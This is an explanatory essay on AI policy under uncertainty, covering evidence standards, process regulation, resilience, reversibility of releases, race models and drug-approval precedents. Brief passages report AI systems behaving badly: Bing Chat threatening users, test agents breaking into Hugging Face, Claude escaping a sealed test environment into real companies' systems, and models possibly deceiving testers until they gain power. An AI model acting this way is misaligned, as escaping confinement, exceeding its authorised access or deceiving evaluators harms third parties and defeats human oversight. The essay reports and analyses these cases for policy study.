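In AI policy, the argument over precaution is largely about the burden of proof. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, writing that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had opposed the bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties. That same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took a more moderate position, arguing that evidence of risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, which commit them to a drastic course.

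Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all of these statements and reply that too high a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies decide what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can easily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but the same model may still associate groups of people with stereotypes in subtler ways.

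A clean record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28% per flight, so they would be weak evidence of safety even for a machine that engineers understood perfectly.

The most serious charge is that industries have demanded evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues found similar wording in the recent debate over AI. They also complained that five members of Bommasani's group had company ties, which the group's article did not disclose.

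These precedents show that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that those who demand it now are wrong. A list of cases in which people wrongly doubted a harm leaves out the technologies that proved harmless. Regulators also need some standard of evidence to avoid restricting everything that anyone fears.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They think poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

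They list 15 such measures. For instance, a government could require developers to register their most capable models, obtain independent risk assessments, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. It could also protect whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States had fully adopted one.

Developers may object that this means a lot of paperwork, or that it will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that major developers have already promised to do much of it voluntarily, and that if the information persuades legislators to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended.

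By July 2025, the two sides agreed on more than their rhetoric suggested. Bommasani and a larger group of researchers had themselves warned that tobacco and oil companies misused uncertainty. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require public disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They still asked researchers to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. They also recommended *if-then* commitments, in which a government decides in advance how it will respond to particular findings. People can agree on these responses even if they disagree about whether the findings will ever appear.

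If-then commitments also address a weakness of process regulation. Reporting rules make officials more likely to learn of a danger, but they don't stop a deployment. Process rules are therefore enough only if officials have the power to act on what they learn and learn it in time to prevent the harm.

### Resilience instead of delay

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society for harm than hold AI back. They call this *resilience*, which includes measures that make harm less likely when something unexpected happens and limit any harm that does occur. They think precaution suits AI badly because its dangers are so hard to identify before deployment. They also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

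As part of their programme, they want governments to fund research on questions that AI safety researchers have neglected, such as how criminals and other hostile users actually use AI. Databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, so they miss whatever journalists don't cover. Under the programme, officials would also tell researchers which kinds of evidence would be useful, and consider how every AI policy would affect the supply of evidence.

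Other measures would help whether AI develops gradually or becomes superintelligent. These include early warning systems, better defences against cyberattacks, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Someone who wants to slow AI down could support all of them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor later added that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as possible catastrophes.

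Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to catch many failures in the ordinary course of adopting AI. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They infer that a system which interprets commands so literally would never get control of anything important. They acknowledge that a model might deceive its testers and behave well until it had more power, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can solve, partly with the help of AI.

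Resilience works best against harms that people survive. In the version of the base case where a harmful technology kills everyone, suppose that good defences give society a chance q of surviving the accident and withdrawing the technology. Deploying now is then worth:

11 − 0.15(1 − q)V

Deploying is better than waiting only if the chance of survival is above about 83% when the rest of the second period is worth 100, or above about 98% when it is worth 1,000. Resilience can replace delay for cyberattacks, fraud and many accidents, but defences against a disaster that could kill everyone would have to be almost certain to work.

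Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their measures, such as promoting competition among developers, partly by publishing model weights, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. But they also say that policymakers should prefer policies that would do no harm if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. Publishing the weights of a very capable model is hard to reconcile with that advice, because if their view of AI is mistaken, a government can't recall the copies by changing its policy.

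## Can AI deployment be withdrawn, and does waiting help if rivals go on?

Most AI deployments other than published weights can be at least partly undone, though seldom as easily as assumed in the reversible row of the base case. In that two-period case, deploying now is better than waiting only if the company is at least 58% likely to withdraw a technology that the study shows to be harmful. But waiting gains nothing if someone else deploys the same technology in the meantime.

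### How far a deployment can be undone

The table ranks AI deployments from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Deployment | What the developer can take back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted preview | Access for a small, known group | Whatever the group learned or made |
| General access through the developer's servers | Access for everyone | Users' habits, and models that others trained on the outputs |
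| Integration into firms and public services | Access, often after notice and at the customers' expense | Work that people have reorganised around the model |
| Published weights | Nothing | Every copy |
| Damage to third parties | Nothing | The damage |

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, is an example of a preview. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their model of beta tests, people often thought it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about the risks to society. A developer can end a preview with little disruption. But a tester who has used the model to find a flaw in a popular program will still know about the flaw after losing access.

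A developer can also cut off general access through its servers, as happened when Claude Fable 5 was suspended after its June 2026 launch, but users may object. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the old model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI had wanted to simplify its product, and might have refused to restore the model if it had been dangerous. Still, a company is less likely to withdraw a popular model than its technical control suggests.

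Some customers deliberately make withdrawal harder. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes an American national-security memorandum from June 2026 that instructs agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing mission systems on their own. A government has good reason not to let a supplier switch off its systems, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in one might then need the government's consent to withdraw it.

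Once a model's weights are published, nobody's consent would be enough to withdraw it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify it. Chinese rules for public AI services apply to providers in China, but Commey points out that they give regulators no power to recall copies held abroad. Many people who can download a model can't run it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. That limits early use, but the copies will still exist when suitable hardware is cheaper.

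An AI model can damage third parties before any public release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's investigation found that an internal research model was mainly responsible. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes an Anthropic test in which Claude got out of a supposedly sealed environment and entered the systems of three real companies. Delaying public release would not by itself have prevented either break-in.

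After a model is withdrawn, others also keep what they learned from it or made with it. Rivals can *distil* a model, or train another to imitate its outputs, and the second model keeps working after the first is gone. Digital Trends cites a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude's coding tools while developing guidance software for rockets. Claude blocked many of their requests but not all, and the militants did not succeed in developing the weapons. Anthropic could close such users' accounts, but it couldn't recover any code they had saved.

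Reversibility also affects when developers release new versions. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a developer with two options: a *patch*, which costs little and is easy to reverse, and a *pivot*, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. The developer patches when its technical position and reputation have fallen far enough, pivots when they have risen far enough, and otherwise waits. This matches the pattern Buhai sees in the industry, where long quiet spells alternate with small updates and occasional major releases.

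The model also predicts that developers will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release. If so, regulators will get the least new information when they most need it. Buhai proposes testing the prediction against developers' release notes and safety reports. The model leaves out harm to outsiders, who could suffer lasting damage even from a release that the company can easily reverse.

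### Why rivals move early

A company can lose its option to wait if a rival takes the prize first. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000; journal version 2002) models two firms that can each pay to start research towards the same patent, whose value rises and falls unpredictably. A firm with no rival should wait until its expected revenue is well above its cost. Weeds's formula puts that threshold at 1.86 times the cost if the interest rate is 5% and the patent's value has no trend and a yearly volatility of 20%.

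If the first firm to invest takes the whole market, each firm wants to invest just before the other. One of them will therefore invest as soon as expected revenue exceeds the cost, and the option to wait is worth nothing.

Competition can also make firms wait longer. In Weeds's model, the firm that starts second may still make the discovery first. Once one firm starts, the other has less to gain from waiting, so it starts sooner than it otherwise would. Each may therefore hold back to avoid setting off a race, and both may start later than a firm with no rival would. AI developers are already racing to train larger models. They might still hold back from a step that none has taken, such as letting AI run all of its own development, if each could see what the others were doing and respond quickly.

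In the base case, competition weakens the argument for waiting but doesn't necessarily reverse it. Let c be the chance that a rival deploys the same irreversible technology in the first period if the company waits. Waiting is worth 8.5 − 3.5c to society, which is never less than the 5 from deploying now.

Waiting becomes the worse choice if the rival's version is dangerous enough. Suppose it has a 25% chance of being harmful, instead of 15%. Deploying it blind is then worth −5 over the two periods, so the careful company should wait only if c is below about 26%. This assumes that the company keeps the rival's version off the market by deploying first. If the rival would deploy anyway and the harms add up, going first doesn't prevent that danger, and the company should still wait.

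### A catastrophe that everyone shares

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rivals will rush to deploy AGI however bad the possible catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose deploying costs 10 and has an 80% chance of producing a safe system worth 100 to whoever deploys first. Otherwise, each side loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. Deploying first has an expected value of 80 − 200 − 10 = −130. A side that lets its rival deploy the same system gets none of the benefit but still suffers any catastrophe, so its expected value is −200.

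Each side would therefore rather deploy first, although it expects to lose by doing so. The catastrophe lowers both figures by 200, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Tan calls the range of conditions in which a side prefers to deploy first at an expected loss the *suicide region*. In this example, the equations in *The Suicide Region* (2025), an earlier draft, give a region that covers every prize worth between 12.5 and 262.5. A catastrophe ten times as bad would raise the upper limit to about 2,500 and leave the lower limit unchanged.

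The cancellation depends on each side being certain that the other will deploy if it waits. If the other side would deploy with probability c, and otherwise nobody would, going first is better only when c is above 65%. If the loss from the catastrophe were 10,000, the threshold would be 96.5%. A worse catastrophe therefore deters each side more, unless each is sure that the other will go ahead.

Tan's result concerns rivals who are already racing. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that before a race begins, both sides can stably hold back if the risk from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. Once a race is under way, reliable monitoring might restore some restraint by showing each side what the other is doing. But Tan warns that it could also cause a rush near the end, when a side that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an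 unsafe system.

Tan also recommends making whoever deploys liable for a catastrophe and having the winner share the prize. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan thinks liability would still deter developers because they can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the prize for each side to deploy only when it expected to gain.

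Developers who trust their own safety work more than their rivals' have a further reason to rush. Suppose one developer thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. It would rather deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, because it expects −210 if its own system is deployed and −250 if its rival's is. A worse catastrophe would make it more eager to go first. Both developers may believe their own system is safer, though at most one can be right.

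### Does withholding delay attackers or defenders?

A developer that withholds a model's weights delays only people who can't get a similar capability elsewhere. Commey models three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who protect computer systems, often with few resources.

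In Commey's main example, sophisticated adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for an adequate substitute for a model whose weights are withheld, and defenders wait an average of 1.43 years. Withholding the weights gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders. After a year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it would therefore increase the defenders' expected capability more than the adversaries'.

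That doesn't make publication the better policy. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so they would gain nearly the full capability. A model that is much more useful for attack than for defence could also help sophisticated adversaries more than defenders, even if the adversaries would have found a substitute sooner.

Commey compares four policies on a scale of social welfare, using invented values for the benefits and harms. The last column shows how often each policy ranked first across 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of the assumptions.

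| Policy | Welfare in the main example | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then published weights | −1.07 | 31% |
| Published weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access, mainly through the developer's servers | −1.46 | 18% |
| Published weights with few restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 8% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones.

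The speed at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes matters less than you might expect from the paper's title. Controlled access is best in 25% of combinations when that speed is in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 13% when it is in the fastest quarter. The amount of opportunistic misuse matters more. Controlled access is best in under 3% of combinations when there is little such misuse, and in 38% when there is a lot. The benefits of wider access also matter more than the adversaries' speed.

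Giving defenders the model first works only if they use the time to put protection in place. In the main example, Commey's formula gives a selected defender with a six-month head start a 60% chance of doing so before adversaries find a substitute. The chance rises to 70% with a year's head start and never exceeds 72%, however long the head start. If adversaries needed only three months on average and defenders two years, the chance would be only 11% even with an unlimited head start.

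How long adversaries would actually have to wait is unknown. Commey cites a July 2026 finding from Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight systems do about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. This suggests that withholding a model may not delay adversaries for long in cybersecurity. But some could steal a model sooner, and others might take much longer to use a published one.

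The Hugging Face break-in shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. The company's staff wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents, but the commercial models they tried refused requests containing real attack code. They finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, and a developer could keep its restrictions but give identified emergency teams special access.

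The model is mainly about people misusing AI. If the greater danger is losing control of the AI itself, a defender's copy may be as dangerous as an attacker's, and publishing the weights is harder to justify.

### What would an extra year be for?

In 2025 Amodei thought AI's progress was too powerful to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he calls on developers to slow it down. He had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

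Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so he believes "an extra year or two" of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants developers to use the extra time to run their operations more carefully, align models with human values, improve interpretability and test for longer.

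This is an argument for delaying development until research catches up, not for halting it. Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he proposes three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, and check what it does.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
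- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei asks for coordination on the pace because he wants developers to gain time without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead. The evaluators would help, since a company has much less reason to rush if it is confident that its competitors are slowing down too. But evaluators inside American companies would reveal little about Chinese ones.

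Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier AI development. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who also endorsed the call, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse, but developers could still use the unreleased models to build stronger ones.

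### How long is the lead?

People who oppose a slowdown fear that cautious developers would hand the lead to others. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

If a rival refuses to slow down, the leader can wait only as long as its lead lasts, which is roughly the reasoning behind the 12-month limit in Gan's example. Amodei therefore wants export controls on chips, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

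It is hard to say how long America's lead is, because developers on both sides have models they haven't released. Chinese companies make several of the strongest open-weight models, and if their lag on cybersecurity tasks is a fair guide, waiting an extra year or two would use up the whole lead. But a pause might shorten the lead by less than the length of the pause, because rivals who learn from the leader's models would have less to copy. Rivals who make their own advances would keep catching up.

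In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the development of the most capable models. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei believes people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

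The next day Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts Gan used, disagreed about how long this would take. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

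Amodei and Lifland both refuse to let China win the AI race if it won't slow down, but they expect safety research to take very different lengths of time. With a two-year lead, the United States could wait alone for research that takes one year, but would lose its lead long before finishing research that takes ten.

A leader can also affect how fast its rivals move. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push others to adopt them, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. If he is right, a leader that slowed down would take some pressure off its rivals, and they would be less likely to go ahead without it than their present speed suggests.

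## If deployment is allowed on condition of research, does the research get done?

To avoid choosing between research and delay, governments can allow a technology on condition that someone keeps studying it. If the research is done, people get the benefits early and the open questions still get answered. Medicine has formal rules for when to accept a promise of further research, and more than thirty years of evidence on whether companies keep it.

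### Four answers instead of two

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies…*, set out four possible decisions:

- *Approve*: the NHS offers the treatment to every suitable patient.
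- *Approve with research*: the NHS offers it to every suitable patient while researchers collect more evidence.
- *Only in research*: patients can have it only by taking part in a study.
- *Reject*: the NHS doesn't offer it.

They compare these decisions by their effect on the health of all patients, measured in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. The NHS has limited money, so when it pays for one treatment, other patients lose some health. The main calculations assume that other patients lose one QALY for every £20,000 spent.

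The checklist has seven questions, but four matter most. NICE first asks whether the treatment is worth its cost on present evidence. In an ordinary appraisal the answer would decide whether NICE recommends the treatment, but here it only determines what NICE asks next.

NICE then asks whether more evidence is worth having (the "value of information"). If the decision is unlikely to be wrong, or a mistake would do little damage, NICE can usually approve or reject the treatment immediately.

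If more evidence is worth having, NICE needs to know whether researchers could still collect it once the treatment was in general use. They can usually still look for rare side effects, but they may be unable to run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. In that case, approving the treatment would help current patients but deprive later ones of the trial's evidence.

NICE also has to consider the costs the NHS could not recover if it later stopped using a treatment, such as spending on equipment and training. If these costs are large, limiting the treatment to research may be best, even if it seems cost-effective and researchers could still study it after approval.

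The remaining questions are mostly about timing, such as whether a patent will soon expire and lower the price, or whether a better treatment will arrive before the research is finished.

The framework can also recommend approving a treatment that does not look worth its cost, if the evidence can come only from general use and is worth more than the health lost in the meantime. Gans makes a similar argument for deploying a technology to learn about it. *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies with, without, or only in research* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) presents the same rules for use in other countries' health systems.

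### A machine for angina

Enhanced external counterpulsation (EECP) relieves stable angina, a recurring chest pain, by using inflatable cuffs on the legs to improve blood flow to the heart. In the case study by Claxton and colleagues, it costs £4,744 per patient and adds about 0.245 QALYs, or £19,391 per QALY, just within the £20,000 limit. After subtracting the health that the money would have bought elsewhere, the gain is less than three days of full health per patient.

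About 110,000 people were already eligible, and 9,500 more would become eligible each year. Over ten years of use, the total gain would be about 1,400 QALYs, so a planner who looked only at averages would approve the treatment.

The average gain was very uncertain. A trial had found that patients had a better quality of life after 12 months, but experts had to estimate how long the improvement would last. There was only a 43% chance that EECP was worth its cost, though the average gain was still positive because the benefits would be large if they lasted. Removing all the uncertainty immediately would be worth about 9,300 QALYs, over six times the average gain from the treatment, while a £10 million trial would cost the equivalent of 500 QALYs.

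Approval would also commit the NHS to costs it could not recover. The NHS would spend about £170 million, nearly a fifth of the total cost, on machines that last ten years. Each patient's treatment would take about 14 years to improve their health enough to justify its cost. If a trial later showed that the benefits fade, the NHS could stop treating new patients but could not get back what it had already spent.

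The table shows how much health each policy would gain compared with rejecting the treatment.

| Policy | QALYs gained if a trial reports after 3 years | QALYs gained if it reports after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without research | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Approve with research | 3,982 | 2,434 |
| Only in research | 7,596 | 4,012 |

If EECP had no irrecoverable costs, the checklist would lead to approval with research. Because it does, using EECP only in research is better as long as the trial's results arrive within nine years. Angina is a chronic condition, so most patients who miss the treatment during the trial can have it later if the results are good.

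These figures assume a trial that follows patients for four years, so the three-year column is slightly too optimistic. A trial with one year of follow-up would provide about 94% as much value if it reported at the same time, but it could report sooner, which makes it the better choice. It would be worth up to about 3,200 QALYs if it reported after one year, compared with about 2,200 for a four-year trial that reported after four years.

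Clopidogrel, a drug that helps prevent blood clots, is a harder case. Patients need it immediately after a heart attack or a similar emergency, so they can't wait for a trial. But once it was in general use, researchers probably couldn't run the trial needed to compare different lengths of treatment. Restricting the drug to research would be justified only if the trial reported within three years, and even a one-year trial would not justify it if the chance of reporting was 50%. Claxton and colleagues therefore favoured approval, which was also NICE's decision in 2004.

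If researchers could have run that trial while every patient had access to the drug, and finished it within two years, the NHS would have gained the equivalent of another £30 million. Approval with research is clearly attractive in such cases, provided the research happens.

### Why approval discourages research

Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish studying it, because good results may add little to sales and bad results could end them. Patients have less reason to enrol in a trial that might give them a placebo when they can get the drug from their doctor. Doctors may also think it unethical to assign treatments at random after an official body has recommended one.

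NICE has no good way to enforce the promise. It could withdraw its approval from a treatment if the maker failed to do the research. But the evidence about the treatment would be the same as before, so NICE would be denying the treatment to future patients to punish a company. Claxton and colleagues conclude that the threat is neither ethical nor credible. They suggest examining contracts with credible penalties, such as a lower price for the drug.

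Restricting a treatment to use in research preserves the maker's incentive to do the research. The maker can accept limited sales, lower its price until approval becomes worthwhile, or do the research before asking for approval. It may also decide that the study isn't worth paying for, in which case the restriction amounts to a rejection unless public funds cover the trial.

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature births, shows how these problems can combine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2011 on condition that its maker complete a larger trial. The injection was already common in the United States, and fewer than a quarter of the trial's 1,708 participants came from there. In 2019 the trial showed no reduction in premature births. The maker resisted withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

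### The American record

The FDA approved Makena through its *accelerated approval* route, which it created in 1992. A company can use this route to sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a *surrogate* measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, the FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals in that period. In the first decade most were for infectious diseases, especially HIV, but from 2012 onwards 83% were for cancer.

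*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had given regular approval to 29 (63%), so at least nine gained it without a trial showing either benefit. Another 10 (22%) had lost their approval, and seven (15%) still had no final decision after a median of 6.3 years.

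Companies finish most of the trials, but often late. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers a larger sample of 167 uses of cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had given 61% of them regular approval, 19% had lost their approval, and 20% were still undecided. Some of the undecided ones had been approved less than two years earlier, so they were not necessarily overdue.

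*Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Before and After Confirmation of Benefit* examines 38 drugs approved from 2012 to 2017. The median deadline the FDA set for their confirmatory trials was 49 months. Sixteen of the drugs had not gained regular approval by the end of the study. The trials were unfinished for nine of these and had ended without reported results for three.

A finished trial may also fail to answer the question that mattered. For 23 of the 38 drugs, every confirmatory trial relied on another surrogate measure. Liu and colleagues looked at 48 uses that had gained regular approval and found that only 19 had gained it on evidence that patients lived longer. For 21, the evidence was that patients went longer before their cancer got worse, and for one, the FDA granted approval despite a negative trial. Often the regular approval was for a different use, such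 as an earlier stage of treatment, which could leave the original question open.

The other drugs may work despite these figures. Some trials were still running, and a later treatment can hide an earlier drug's effect on survival. But patients often did not know whether the drugs would help them live longer or feel better, which the confirmatory trials were supposed to find out.

A long wait for regular approval can be a warning about a drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* compares 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually gained regular approval. The most beneficial drugs tended to gain it fastest, while drugs that initially showed little benefit or raised safety concerns took longer. This could be because companies hurry to publish good news, but it could also be because small benefits are harder to detect. A trial looking for an effect half as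 large needs about four times as many patients.

Withdrawals seem to have become faster, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for the earliest approvals in their sample to 3.6 years for the latest. However, they published in 2024, so they could count the withdrawal of a drug approved in 2017 only if it happened within about seven years. The comparison therefore leaves out slow withdrawals among the newer drugs.

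Congress strengthened the system in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days. The law also simplified the process for withdrawing approval, and an FDA spokesperson expected withdrawals to be quicker (HealthDay, 2024).

Requiring the trial to start early helps with recruitment, because many patients may join before they can get the drug elsewhere. It doesn't ensure that the trial measures the right outcome or that the FDA acts on bad results. It is also too soon to judge the law by finished trials. If the FDA still allows about four years to complete them, trials for the first drugs approved under the law are not due until 2027.

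### Patients who cannot wait

The best argument for early approval is that some patients would die before the confirmatory trial ended. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found that accelerated approval came about 4.5 years sooner for 57 uses of drugs for conditions other than cancer. Someone with an untreatable disease that kills within two years would not live to take a drug that arrived 4.5 years later.

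The early record supports this defence. By the end of 2021, the FDA had converted 44 of the 52 accelerated approvals it granted from 1992 to 2001 into regular approvals. People with HIV would have gained little by waiting for perfect evidence about drugs that proved effective.

The defence is weaker when patients have other treatments, since they may give up a better one for the new drug. Even patients with no alternative can be harmed by a drug that doesn't work, because its side effects may spoil the time they have left. The FDA often added its most serious type of warning to the non-cancer drugs after they went on sale. One of those drugs stayed on the market for more than 11 years before losing its approval for lack of evidence that it worked.

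### How reliable does the promise have to be?

The two-period base case gives a rough answer. Let p be the chance that the study finishes in time if people hold the technology back. Let s be the chance that, after an early release, the study finishes in time *and* the developer withdraws a technology that proves harmful. Then:

Waiting is worth 2.5 + 6p

Releasing now is worth 5 + 6s

Waiting is better only if p exceeds s by more than about 42 percentage points. Suppose the study is certain to finish if people wait, so p is 100%. After a release, it has a 75% chance of finishing, and the developer has a 75% chance of acting on bad results, so s is about 56%. The gap is about 44 points, and waiting is slightly better. But if the developer needs income from sales to pay for the study, and p is therefore only 80%, releasing the technology is better. A poor record after approval is therefore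 not enough to justify delay, and a regulator needs to compare how likely the research is under each policy.

### Research duties for AI

As of late 2026, AI laws impose some duties that continue after a model's release. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Several leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that includes monitoring after release and access for independent evaluators, though Meta refused to sign. The Act's separate monitoring duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, do not apply yet.

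California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

These are mainly duties to assess, monitor and report. They don't require a specific study to answer an open question about a particular model by a certain date, the way the FDA does for a drug. They are closer to what Casper and colleagues call process regulation.

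The public can learn little about whether AI developers comply. Under the European code, developers send their detailed safety reports to the Commission's AI Office, which doesn't routinely publish them. California's first summary of incidents is not due until 2027 and will be anonymized. By contrast, the FDA publishes lists of the trials that drug companies still have to complete, so outsiders can count how many are late.

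Companies have made research promises of their own, usually without deadlines. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards against biological weapons, it said it would keep evaluating the danger and might relax the safeguards if the model turned out to be safer, but it set no deadline for reaching a conclusion.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for alignment was more specific. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, less than a year later. Unnamed people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI's models stayed on the market because their release did not depend on the pledge. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic could make such promises easier to check, if they are free to publish what they find.

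### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Some of the reasons drug trials run late don't apply to AI. An AI developer already has records of how people use its models and can give different versions to different users, so it doesn't need to persuade people to enrol. For many questions, research after release should be easier than in medicine. The greater difficulty is making the developer do the research and disclose the results.

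AI is also harder to study than a drug. A drug is approved for specific uses, so researchers know which patients to recruit and which outcomes to measure. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and a good trial of its medical advice provides almost no evidence about whether it helps criminals attack computers.

Control groups are also harder to find for some effects. Researchers can randomly give a model to some novices and compare their work with that of novices who don't have it. But if AI changes the job market for everyone, there is no unaffected group to compare with.

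NICE can refuse to pay for a treatment, and the FDA can keep a drug off the American market. No US authority has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model that breaks the rules, but only after its release.

AI models are also replaced quickly. The FDA typically allowed 49 months for a confirmatory trial, more than twice as long as GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT after its release in May 2024. A study that took that long would describe a model most people had stopped using, and its findings might not apply to the replacement.

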